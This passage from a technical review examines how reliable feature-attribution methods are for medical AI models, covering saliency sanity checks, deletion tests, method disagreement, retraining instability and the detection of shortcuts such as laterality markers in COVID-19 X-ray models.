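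Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps for a random network differed substantially from their maps for a trained one. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, produced nearly the same map for both networks, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that these methods had done well on earlier measures of quality.

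With integrated gradients, the correlation between the old and new attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, but only when they took the signs into account. A bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the attribution map after they had randomised several blocks of layers. This is because the method multiplies the slopes by the picture itself, so the picture's shapes remain even when the slopes are noise.

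This casts doubt on one of the first medical uses of integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The attributions fell on the lesions, negative in the middle and positive around the rim, and they inferred that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. It may, but a lesion has an edge whatever the network has learned, and they used a black reference, which they say can bring out edges more cleanly. Running the same image through a randomised copy of the network would show how much of the positive rim comes from the photograph rather than from what the network learned.

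*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task. It placed two objects in each picture and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object for each network and passed the test. By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. Developers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations after randomisation as support for a new image classifier. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but the map can still highlight the wrong region.

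### Heat maps against radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues measured how accurately seven widely used heat-map methods located ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose on chest X-rays, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs (Harvard Medical School, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*). All seven consistently did worse than radiologists (Ridley, *Solving the 'black box'*). For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

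The coarse grid probably explains part of that gap. A common score for such comparisons is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a heat map marks a single cell of 25 square centimetres around a one-centimetre nodule, the score is about 0.03, even though the map marks the right place. If it marks 120 square centimetres around an effusion of 100, the score is 0.83.

The benchmark cannot distinguish a poor heat map from a poor model. If a network detects fluid in the lungs by using something outside the lungs, a faithful map will miss the fluid and get a low score. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. The map is therefore likely to be least accurate in doubtful cases, when a radiologist would most want a second opinion. The study is four years old and newer networks may do better, but its results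 remain relevant because Grad-CAM is still the most common explanation method for medical images in the reviews counted earlier.

In a 2026 preprint, Murtaza proposes replacing the heat map with a generated healthy version of the patient's scan, so that the difference between the two images marks the disease. He argues that a classifier needs only the few features that separate the classes, so its heat map may leave out other visible signs of disease. For example, it might highlight only one of three tuberculous lesions in a lung. His method trains one network to turn a diseased scan into a believable healthy version and another to turn it back, with a penalty if the result differs from the original. He tested it on artificial images, tuberculosis X-rays and brain-tumour scans.

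A radiologist may find such a pair of images easier to judge than a blurry heat map. But the difference between the images shows what the generating network changed, and that network learned what distinguishes diseased scans from healthy ones in its training data. If a scan has three lesions and the classifier relies on only one, the explanation would still mark all three. Murtaza presents this completeness as an advantage, which it is for finding disease. A developer who wants to know what the classifier uses would still have to run it on the altered scan, restore the lesions one at a time and record how its output changes.

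## Tests of whether attributions are right

An analyst can check an attribution against the weights in the three-word model, but nobody can read a deep network that way, which is why developers use methods such as LIME and integrated gradients. Researchers therefore have no known correct attributions to compare against. Instead, they test for something a correct attribution should lead to, such as a drop in the predicted probability when the top-ranked words are removed. Every such test can reject a correct attribution or accept an incorrect one.

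| Test | What the researcher measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | How far the output falls without the top-ranked inputs | Inputs that can replace each other; the effect of the damaged text itself |
| Insertion | How far the output rises when the top-ranked inputs return to an empty or masked text | Inputs that work only in combination |
| Top-k agreement | How many of the k highest-ranked inputs two lists share | Order and sign; whether either list is right |
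| Rank correlation | How similarly two lists order all inputs (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) | Differences at the top, if unimportant inputs fill the rest |
| Repeatability across seeds | How much attributions change after a rerun or retraining from another random start | A mistake that the method repeats every time |
| Overlap with clinicians' marks | How many top-ranked inputs fall in the passages or regions a clinician marked | Whether the model uses them |
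| Planted cues | Whether the list contains a cue that the researcher made the model rely on | How the method performs on ordinary cues |

Overlap with clinicians' marks measures plausibility. The other tests concern faithfulness or stability, though agreement between two methods is only indirect evidence of either.

### A deletion test on three words

The three-word model gives the call about the husband's arm a stroke probability of 0.62. It uses "numb" and "suddenly" but not "husband". Suppose three methods each name two words as the most important. For each method, the analyst deletes the first word, then the second as well, and averages the two drops in probability.

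| Words named, in order | Probability after one deletion | After two | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| numb, suddenly | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| suddenly, numb | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| husband, numb | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The list that includes the ignored word clearly does worse. But the test barely separates the correct order from the reversed one, because deleting either word alone brings the probability close to zero.

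Comprehensiveness is the average drop in probability when the top-ranked words are deleted. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a low value is good. In the example, the full text gives a probability of 0.62. Keeping only "numb" lowers it to 0.12, a drop of 0.50, while keeping both words leaves it at 0.62. Some studies delete every word, one at a time in order of rank, and report the area under the resulting curve, which is small if the probability falls early. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds words in order of rank, so a large area is better.

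Deletion tests share a weakness with single-word occlusion. If either "slurred" or "incoherent" is enough to produce a model's prediction, a correct list of important words includes both. But a test that stopped after deleting one word would give that list a score of zero, because the remaining word would keep the prediction unchanged.

### When the damaged text misleads the test

A faithful list can also fail because deletion, like LIME, feeds the model broken text. Suppose a network relies on "numb" in ordinary calls but also gives a high probability to any transcript full of gaps. Deleting "numb" and 29 other words removes the evidence but adds gaps, so the probability hardly changes. The list then fails the test even though it correctly identified the words the network relied on in the intact call.

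The result of a word-removal test can depend on how the words are removed. In the single-author preprint *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On short triage notes, deleting words in random order lowered the probability of the model's chosen answer by an average of 0.056. Replacing them with a placeholder lowered it by 0.111, although both operations remove the same information. For the words that Kernel SHAP ranked highest, the drop was smaller with the placeholder (0.426) than with deletion (0.453). Switching from deletion to the placeholder therefore reduced Kernel SHAP's lead over a random list from 0.40 to 0.32.

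One remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs describe a language model that learns by restoring hidden words, so a text with hidden words is a normal input for it. They report benchmark scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used more computing power. The model is general-purpose, so developers would have to train a clinical classifier in the same way to get the benefit.

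### Comparing two top-five lists

Suppose a developer explains another stroke call by single-word deletion and by Shapley values, and the two methods rank ten words as follows:

| Word | Rank by deletion | Rank by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| numb | 1 | 2 |
| suddenly | 2 | 6 |
| left | 3 | 1 |
| arm | 4 | 5 |
| ambulance | 5 | 7 |
| slurred | 6 | 3 |
| husband | 7 | 8 |
| speech | 8 | 4 |
| minutes | 9 | 10 |
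| please | 10 | 9 |

The two top fives share "numb", "left" and "arm", so the agreement is three out of five, or 60%. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between each word's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

The squared differences add up to 54 and n is 10, so ρ is 0.67. Whether this is good depends on the length of the call. Two random top fives share at least three words half the time when drawn from ten words, but only about three times in a thousand when drawn from 60. A report of "60% agreement" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of inputs.

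Different attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and practitioners have no accepted rule for choosing between them. Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022.

Delaunay includes an artificial note about a woman who "presents to the emergency department", has been seizing for over five minutes and has a blood pressure of 68/40. Single-word deletion gives "emergency" an attribution of 0.03. Kernel SHAP gives it 0.22, second only to "seizing" with 0.27. Both may be correct. Deletion tests the word in the full note, which contains much better evidence than the name of the department. Kernel SHAP also averages over copies with few words left, where "emergency" may be the best clue remaining. A clinician who saw only the SHAP list could easily conclude that the word had swayed the model, although removing it would hardly change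 the result.

### Three predictions from hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six attribution methods on records from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital patients. They trained three networks to predict each of death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) from diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time. The networks were a recurrent network, which reads the record step by step, a transformer, which is built on attention, and a recurrent network with an attention layer. They applied the methods to about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

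| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Fan and colleagues consider DeepLIFT, GIM and LIME too unreliable to trust. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the layers, and GIM adjusts gradients for the way attention layers compensate for changes. The finding on LIME is less certain because they gave it only 200 altered copies per patient, and sampling noise may explain part of its poor result. The number of comparisons is also small. A method no better than chance would beat a random ranking in at least six of nine independent comparisons about one time in four, and these comparisons were not independent because they reused the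 same three datasets.

Fan and colleagues make a stronger case for gradient-weighted attention than exists for attention weights alone. The method multiplies the weights by their gradients, which indicate whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and combines the results across layers. It was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. It did poorly only for the transformer on length of stay, and that network was right 24% of the time, compared with 58% to 59% for the other two. They also suggest adding attention layers to recurrent networks to make them easier to explain, and report that this did not harm performance. Their figures support this for death and length of stay, but for ketoacidosis the F1 score fell from 0.17 to 0.06, although measures that do not depend on a threshold changed much less.

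They also call Kernel SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible, estimating that it would take 300 hours and 64 hours, respectively, to explain all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset. That rules out routine use on whole populations for a team with similar equipment. But each patient would take only about eight seconds with Kernel SHAP and less than two with LIME, so a hospital could use either to explain one alert at a time. The deletion results are therefore the better reason to prefer other methods.

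### Heartbeats checked against guidelines

On an electrocardiogram (ECG), each heartbeat includes a tall spike called the QRS complex, followed by a nearly flat stretch called the ST segment. Following guidelines, cardiologists look for ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) in the ST segment and for bundle branch block (a fault in electrical conduction) in the shape of the QRS complex. These regions can therefore serve as a reference for checking attributions, without anyone having to mark individual recordings.

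Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, trained a separate network for each of four heart conditions and explained the networks' correct positive predictions with 13 gradient-based methods. They added up the positive attributions over many heartbeats and calculated the share that fell in the region named in the guidelines.

| Method | Ischaemia: share in ST segment | Right bundle branch block: share in QRS complex |
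|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Plain gradient | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 29.0% | 96.2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 4.6% | 97.0% |
| The same, with the signal's sign instead of its size | 63.8% | 87.0% |

An attribution method that works well for one condition can fail for another. Relevance propagation was almost perfect for bundle branch blocks but did far worse than random attributions for ischaemia. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance for at least one of the four conditions.

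The likely reason is that many of these methods multiply the gradient by the signal or by its distance from a reference, so a tall spike gets a large attribution and a flat stretch gets a small one. The rank correlation between attribution and signal height averaged 0.69 for integrated gradients. The SIGN variants multiply by +1 or −1 instead, which removes this effect of wave height.

One model can produce both 4.6% and 63.8% if the two methods measure different things, although Gumpfer and colleagues argue that it cannot. An almost flat ST segment contributes little by definition when it is measured against a flat line, just as a black pixel contributes nothing against a black reference. The model could still respond strongly to small changes there. But a cardiologist would take either picture to show which part of the heartbeat the model relied on, and the two would lead to opposite conclusions.

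The study tests whether the attributions are plausible, as Gumpfer and colleagues point out. They did not alter the ST segment to see whether the networks depend on it. If the ischaemia network had learned to use the QRS complex instead, a method that highlighted the ST segment would score well despite misrepresenting what the network used. All four networks were accurate, but that doesn't rule this out.

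### Planted cues in triage notes

When researchers plant cues, they know at least part of the correct answer in advance. Delaunay built 300 emergency-department notes from templates, 100 each for immediate, urgent and non-urgent cases. Each note has two neutral sentences and one or two with real signs of its category. A third of the notes also contain an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a relative insisting that the patient be seen first.

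In a separate test, the model gets an extra instruction to class a harmless note as an emergency if it contains a code word such as "velvet". Because the code word has no medical meaning, it should be the only reason the answer changes. Some instructions name two or three code words, any one of which is enough, which recreates the "slurred" and "incoherent" problem with a known answer.

| Method | Average drop when deleting top-ranked words | Top-ranked words in the clinical sentences | Code words found, two present | Code words found, three present |
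|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word deletion | 0.433 | 55.1% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| LIME | 0.464 | 50.0% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.453 | 48.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Random ranking | 0.056 | 32.5% | 0% | 40.5% |

Single-word deletion ranks first on plausibility but last of the three methods in the deletion test. A developer who chose a method by its overlap with clinical signs would therefore pick the one most likely to miss interchangeable cues. When only one code word was present, all three methods always ranked it first.

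The alarming sentences contained 13% to 16% of the top-ranked words, compared with 26% for a random ranking. This is mildly reassuring about the model, but it can't show that the attributions are right, because Delaunay knows that a worried relative should not affect the model's answer but doesn't know whether the model ignores that detail. The code words are better evidence because the researcher could check that adding them changed the answer.

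There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The first two columns come from the smallest model, which classified only 63.7% of the triage notes correctly. The larger models classified 97% to 100% correctly, but Delaunay tested word attributions for three of them on 12 triage notes each and did not test the largest. The code-word figures come from 28 evaluations for each number of words, which the preprint describes as all the cases in which the four models followed the instruction. But with 16 two-word cases and two questions about each, the three models that usually followed it should have produced close to 90 on their own. A random ranking also found none of the code words in one test and 40.5% in the other, which suggests that the results depend on a handful of notes. Further tests will probably confirm that single-word deletion fails, because the failure follows from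 its arithmetic, but LIME's exact score may change.

Template notes are also much tidier than transcripts of real calls. A planted code word is either present or absent in a note, but a caller may describe numbness in several ways, and the speech recogniser may miss some of them.

### Equally accurate models with different lists

Attributions can change between versions of a model even if every list is faithful. In the earlier example, "numb" and "arm" nearly always occur together. One network adds 3 to the logit for "numb" and nothing for "arm", another does the reverse, and a third adds 1.5 for each. All three give the same answer whenever both words occur, so they fit the training data almost equally well. The random starting weights and the order of the training calls determine which one training produces.

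Two networks can have similar accuracy but rely on different words, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. The correct list for the first network has "numb" at the top and omits "arm", while the correct list for the second has "arm" at the top and omits "numb". If the service retrains the model next year and gets the second network, the accuracy figures may look the same, but last year's published list will be wrong for the new model. The difference can also affect patients. For example, if a new speech recogniser often misses "arm", the second network may make more mistakes than the first.

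Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, measured such changes in models that detect dementia from speech. The test set had 48 transcripts, half of them from people with dementia, of participants describing the Cookie Theft picture, a kitchen scene in which a boy reaches for a cookie jar while a sink overflows. The main model placed each transcript in a template ending in "Patient has diagnosis" and a blank, then filled in the blank. Across five training runs from different random starting points, its accuracy averaged 82.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, equivalent to less than one transcript in the test set.

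The attributions, computed with integrated gradients, varied much more:

| Word | Mean attribution towards dementia | Standard deviation across five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| reach | +0.25 | 0.19 |
| cookies | +0.11 | 0.19 |
| okay | −0.52 | 0.37 |
| uh | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| curtains | −0.10 | 0.02 |

For "cookies", the spread is larger than the mean, so the word may well have counted towards dementia in some runs and against it in others. Of the 20 words with the most extreme means, only seven had a mean more than twice its standard deviation. Integrated gradients uses no random sampling, so these differences come from the retrained networks rather than from noise in the method.

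Averaging attributions over training runs gives a steadier list, but the average may not describe any of the five networks. If a word gets +0.3 in three runs and −0.2 in two, its average of +0.1 is wrong for all of them. This problem does not affect the Copenhagen stroke model, because its output is an average over five networks. Its attributions could still change if the developers trained five new networks.

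Even the attributions for a single run did poorly in the dementia study. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde masked the words with the highest positive attributions and subtracted the new probability of dementia from the original one. They also restored those words to a masked transcript and measured the rise. Faithful attributions should give positive numbers in both tests. These are the results for the top 20% of words:

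| Model | Accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the blank | 82.9% | 0.006 | −0.035 |
| Ordinary classifier, transcript only | 80.8% | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary classifier, with the template | 80.8% | 0.043 | 0.079 |

For the most accurate model, restoring the words that supposedly indicated dementia lowered the predicted probability of dementia. The two ordinary classifiers did better, including the one that read the same template, so the template's wording alone can't explain the failure. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the blank-filling model combines evidence in ways that no list of single words can represent. Their description of the insertion test is unclear, however. As literally described, the test compares the same two transcripts as the deletion test, so it should produce the same numbers. It presumably started from a transcript with more words masked,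 which would make the odd-input problem worse.

### What survives a change of method or seed

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also explained one of the five blank-filling networks with Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring words. It highlighted the same kinds of words as integrated gradients: objects and actions in the picture, conversational words such as "well", and fragments left over from processing the text. But the two methods gave the same direction for only 11 of the 20 words with the most extreme averages under integrated gradients, when chance would give about ten. The rank correlation was 0.36, which could easily be chance with so few words.

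"Reach" pointed towards dementia under both methods, but "cookies" pointed towards it under integrated gradients and away from it under SHAP. Even within the SHAP results, "dry" counted towards dementia and "drying" against it. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from comparing an average over five networks with a single network, so the disagreement is an upper estimate of the effect of the method alone. Still, a clinician who read meaning into the direction of "cookies" would be interpreting a result that depends on the developer's software.

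Sampling adds a smaller error. Delaunay explained ten texts using 1,024 altered copies of each and compared the results with explanations based on fewer copies. For both LIME and Kernel SHAP, the explanations from 512 copies shared 77% to 84% of the words in the top fifth of the list with those from 1,024. With 128 copies, the overlap was 59% to 70%. More computing time reduces this error but not the disagreements between methods or between retrained networks.

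A method that does well on one kind of data may not do well on another either. Integrated gradients beat a random ranking in every test on hospital records but fell below chance for two of the four heart conditions. These results don't contradict each other, because Fan and colleagues measured the effect of removing inputs and Gumpfer and colleagues measured agreement with guidelines, but neither study is enough to recommend a method for both kinds of data.

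The finding that held up best is that when a single word determines the answer, all the methods Delaunay tested find it. Attributions also seem reliable about the broad kind of evidence a model uses, at least in the dementia transcripts. They are often unreliable about the exact ranking of words, the sign of a word in the middle of the list, and the share given to a quiet part of a signal. For the Copenhagen stroke list, "the model responds to words about speech and one side of the body" is therefore a safer reading than "double vision matters more than sudden onset".

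## Searching for wrong cues with attributions and by reading errors

Developers who use attributions to look for faults can work with an imprecise ranking, because they only need to notice that a model relies on something it shouldn't. They are usually looking for a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. For example, one network that detected hip fractures relied on the type of scanner used. A model with a shortcut can do very well in testing and then fail at a hospital that uses different equipment.

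### From a suspicious cue to a proof

A search for a shortcut has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for a large sample of cases.
2. Look for a cue that has no medical reason to matter.
3. Turn the suspicion into a prediction that could fail, such as "adding this cue to a healthy patient's scan will raise the logit".
4. Remove or alter the cue, keep everything else the same and record how the output changes. Then measure the model's accuracy on data from elsewhere, where the cue may no longer go together with the disease.

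The first three steps only raise a suspicion, because the attribution may be unfaithful and an odd cue may be harmless. The fourth step shows whether the model uses the cue and whether its accuracy drops without it.

Miok and colleagues stopped at the second step in their 2025 study of discharge summaries, where LIME ranked underscores highly. The underscores probably stand for removed names and dates. To finish the search, a developer could replace them with invented names and dates, check whether the predictions change, and then test the model on records from a hospital that hides names differently.

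The Copenhagen stroke data could contain a shortcut too. About 2.5% of the training calls from the emergency line concerned a stroke, compared with 0.25% of those from the helpline. Any phrase typical of the emergency line was therefore associated with a tenfold higher stroke rate, whatever the caller described, and "ambulance" may rank first partly for this reason. Wenstrup and colleagues also trained networks without the emergency calls, and a word list from those networks would show whether "ambulance" still ranks first.

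### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. Many of the teams had taken their COVID-19 images from one set of sources and all their other images from another. DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset copied this design, with 408 COVID-19 images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 other images from one American hospital. A network could classify every image in it correctly by recognising where the image came from. The second dataset was meant to be cleaner, with both groups of images from the Valencia region of Spain, although those without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and a different period.

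DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes a version of the study, gives these results:

| Training data | AUROC on new images from the same sources | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Journal figures and American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second about 60%. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop. The researchers also tested whether the drop could have occurred because disease was more obvious in journal figures than in images labelled from a laboratory test. The drop remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

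The researchers then made heat maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The letters looked different in the COVID-19 images than in the others.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between two X-rays to test whether the model used them. The image without COVID-19 had a logit of −13.86, a probability of about one in a million. With the marker from the COVID-19 image, its logit rose to −0.01, or about 50%. The logit of the COVID-19 image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the COVID-19 image's logit by more than the marker did, and only four raised the other image's logit by more.

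They also moved a patient's shoulders into the top corners of an image, where shoulders tended to appear in COVID-19 images. This raised the logit by about 6.5, but the probability stayed below 1%. Both effects also appeared when they repeated the experiments on a random sample of X-rays.

The researchers removed the markers by cropping each X-ray to its central 75% and retrained the model, but it did no better on the other dataset. DeGrave suspects that the model switched to other shortcuts, such as the position of the shoulder blades or the size of the heart's shadow. This is the same problem as with "slurred" and "incoherent", but in training. The swap shows that the original model used the markers, and the retraining shows that they were not its only fault. A developer who cropped the images without retesting on outside data could have believed the model was fixed.

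Better data helped more. When the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and period, the AUROC on the first dataset rose from 0.70 to 0.80, even though the new training set was about a twentieth of the size. The heat maps also shifted towards the lungs, but some attention to shortcuts remained. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still named shortcuts such as patient positioning and text annotations as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable COVID-19 models. Its software checks a collection of X-rays before training and suggests which images a person should review.

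A test on outside data can also miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. In each, a higher share of men than of women had COVID-19. When the researchers retrained their networks to predict a patient's sex, the AUROC was about 0.95 or higher even on the other dataset. Some of the COVID-19 model's remaining AUROC of 0.76 may come from recognising men. This experiment shows only that the cue was available, since the researchers did not change a patient's apparent sex and rerun the COVID-19 model.

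### When nobody suspects the cue

DeGrave and colleagues had good reasons to look at the markers. Accuracy had already dropped on outside data, and an earlier study had found that pneumonia models could learn from text on X-rays. A developer checking a new model may have no such clues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations still help without them.

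They planted shortcuts in the training images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing arthritis on knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, and appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty. To test whether a network had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and class.

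They then compared heat maps using a score for visual similarity. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the scores for the tag on hand X-rays (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image):

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of an image with the tag, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
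| Sound model's map of the same image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an image without the tag, against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag is in the image, the maps highlight it for the faulty model, but almost as clearly for the sound model, whose output does not depend on it. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore still has to alter the tag and rerun the model to check whether the model relies on it. Guided backpropagation had the highest score for the faulty model but also the worst false alarms, perhaps because it behaves much like an edge detector and a tag has many edges.

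The last row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault. Their scores support this less clearly than their wording suggests, because for three of the four methods the two models' maps were only weakly similar. But most developers have no sound copy of their model for comparison, and the maps of two sound models might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Even if the maps contain traces of a shortcut, a developer still has to notice them.

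Adebayo and colleagues tested this more directly by asking 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. Warning people about possible shortcuts changed neither median. The heat maps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names in advance.

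Even researchers who knew about the blurred background had difficulty detecting it, because it has no distinct shape for a heat map to mark. The experiments covered only images, but Adebayo and colleagues report that a similar study of text by Bastings and colleagues found that how well an attribution method works depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. The COVID-19 study is consistent with these findings, since its markers were visible, present in the images under review and already suspected.

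### Why a sensible top 30 is weak evidence

Several teams had already checked their COVID-19 models with heat maps and reported no shortcuts. The team behind COVID-Net, a well-known model, published maps for three images, and other teams published one to three. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network of the same design on similar data and saw the same large drop in performance on outside images. If a shortcut is visible in one map out of ten, there is a 73% chance that none of three randomly chosen maps will show it. A reader would need 29 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it.

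Examining more heat maps may not be enough to find wrong cues. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report heat maps that highlighted areas radiologists also considered important, yet their experiments still showed signs of bias from the choice of database. A network can base its output on the right part of the lung but respond to something irrelevant there, such as how sharp the image is.

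A ranked list of 30 words summarises many more cases than a few heat maps, but it can hide a shortcut in other ways, for example when the shortcut is spread over too many words. Suppose five symptom words in a call each add 0.5 to the logit, and 150 ordinary words that are typical of one telephone line each add 0.02. The ordinary words add 3.0 and the symptoms add only 2.5, but the list would show only the symptoms.

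A shortcut can also be a sensible word, as "ambulance" may be when the call-taker says it. A shortcut that affects only a small group, such as callers from one nursing home, may never rank high across all calls. Interchangeable cues may also be missing from the list.

A developer can look for some spread-out cues without using attributions. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the property is available as a shortcut. The researchers found that sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test does not show whether a particular model uses the property, and it covers only properties the researchers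 thought to test. For calls, a developer could do the same with call length, the telephone line or the number of words the recogniser failed to transcribe.

### Comparing groups of patients

Researchers have found some of the best-known medical shortcuts by comparing a model's results across groups of patients. DeGrave describes models for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains. Doctors insert these tubes after recognising the condition, so the models had partly learned to detect that treatment had begun.

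Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung and 80 of them already have a drain. The model detects the collapse in 76 of the 80 with a drain and 8 of the 20 without. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but it is 95% for patients with a drain, whose doctors already know about the collapse, and 40% for those without, who need the model. A developer can calculate this without a heat map if someone has recorded which patients have drains. Patients with drains may also have larger collapses, so the comparison would not prove that the drain itself makes the difference. Erasing the drains from the images and rerunning the model would test whether it does.

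In another case, researchers compared the outputs of a commercially approved skin-cancer system before and after marking the skin with violet surgical ink. The system relied partly on the ink. Because the lesion was the same each time, this comparison is better evidence than one between different patients.

### Reading the calls that the model got wrong

A developer can also look for what a model's mistakes have in common. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model provided no explanations for its predictions. In *When the machine is wrong* (*Resuscitation*, 2023), Nikolaj Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues studied the model's errors in calls from September 2018 to December 2019. They compared its output for 169,236 calls with the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, and trained auditors then evaluated calls it had misjudged.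 The model had flagged 5,811 calls, with a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity (the share of calls without an arrest that it left unflagged) of 97.1%.

| Mistake | What the auditors found | Share of these mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed arrest | The caller presented a completely different condition | 31% |
| Missed arrest | The caller reported normal breathing | 28% |
| Missed arrest | There was a language barrier | 23% |
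| False alarm | The caller reported that the patient was unconscious | 28% |
| False alarm | The patient was dead, with irreversible signs of death | 13% |

The trial report on the same model, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, lists 1,110 arrests in nearly the same number of calls. Based on that count, the model missed about 170 arrests and raised about 4,900 false alarms.

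These findings are more useful to a call-taker than a list of words. A list might include "breathing", but it would not show that the model tends not to raise an alert when a caller wrongly says that breathing is normal. Callers do make this mistake. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* examined 375 calls that the ambulance service had handled as cardiac arrests. In 32 of them the caller said the patient was breathing, but 22 of those patients were in cardiac arrest. A call-taker who knows this pattern can keep asking about breathing even when no alert appears.

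A word list also can't show a language barrier, because it can't include words that the caller never says or that the recogniser fails to transcribe. In the false alarms about dead patients, the model had correctly detected signs of a lifeless patient, but resuscitation could no longer help. A call-taker can dismiss such an alert after one or two questions, and a developer may not need to change how the model treats the words.

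However, these percentages show how common a feature is among the model's mistakes, not how often the model is wrong when that feature is present. About 39 of the 170 missed arrests involved a language barrier. If 60 of all the arrest calls had one, the model missed 65% of them, and call-takers should be very wary when it raises no alert on such a call. If 260 had one, it missed 15%, the same as for arrests in general. To find out how many there were, auditors would also have to review a sample of the arrests that the model recognised.

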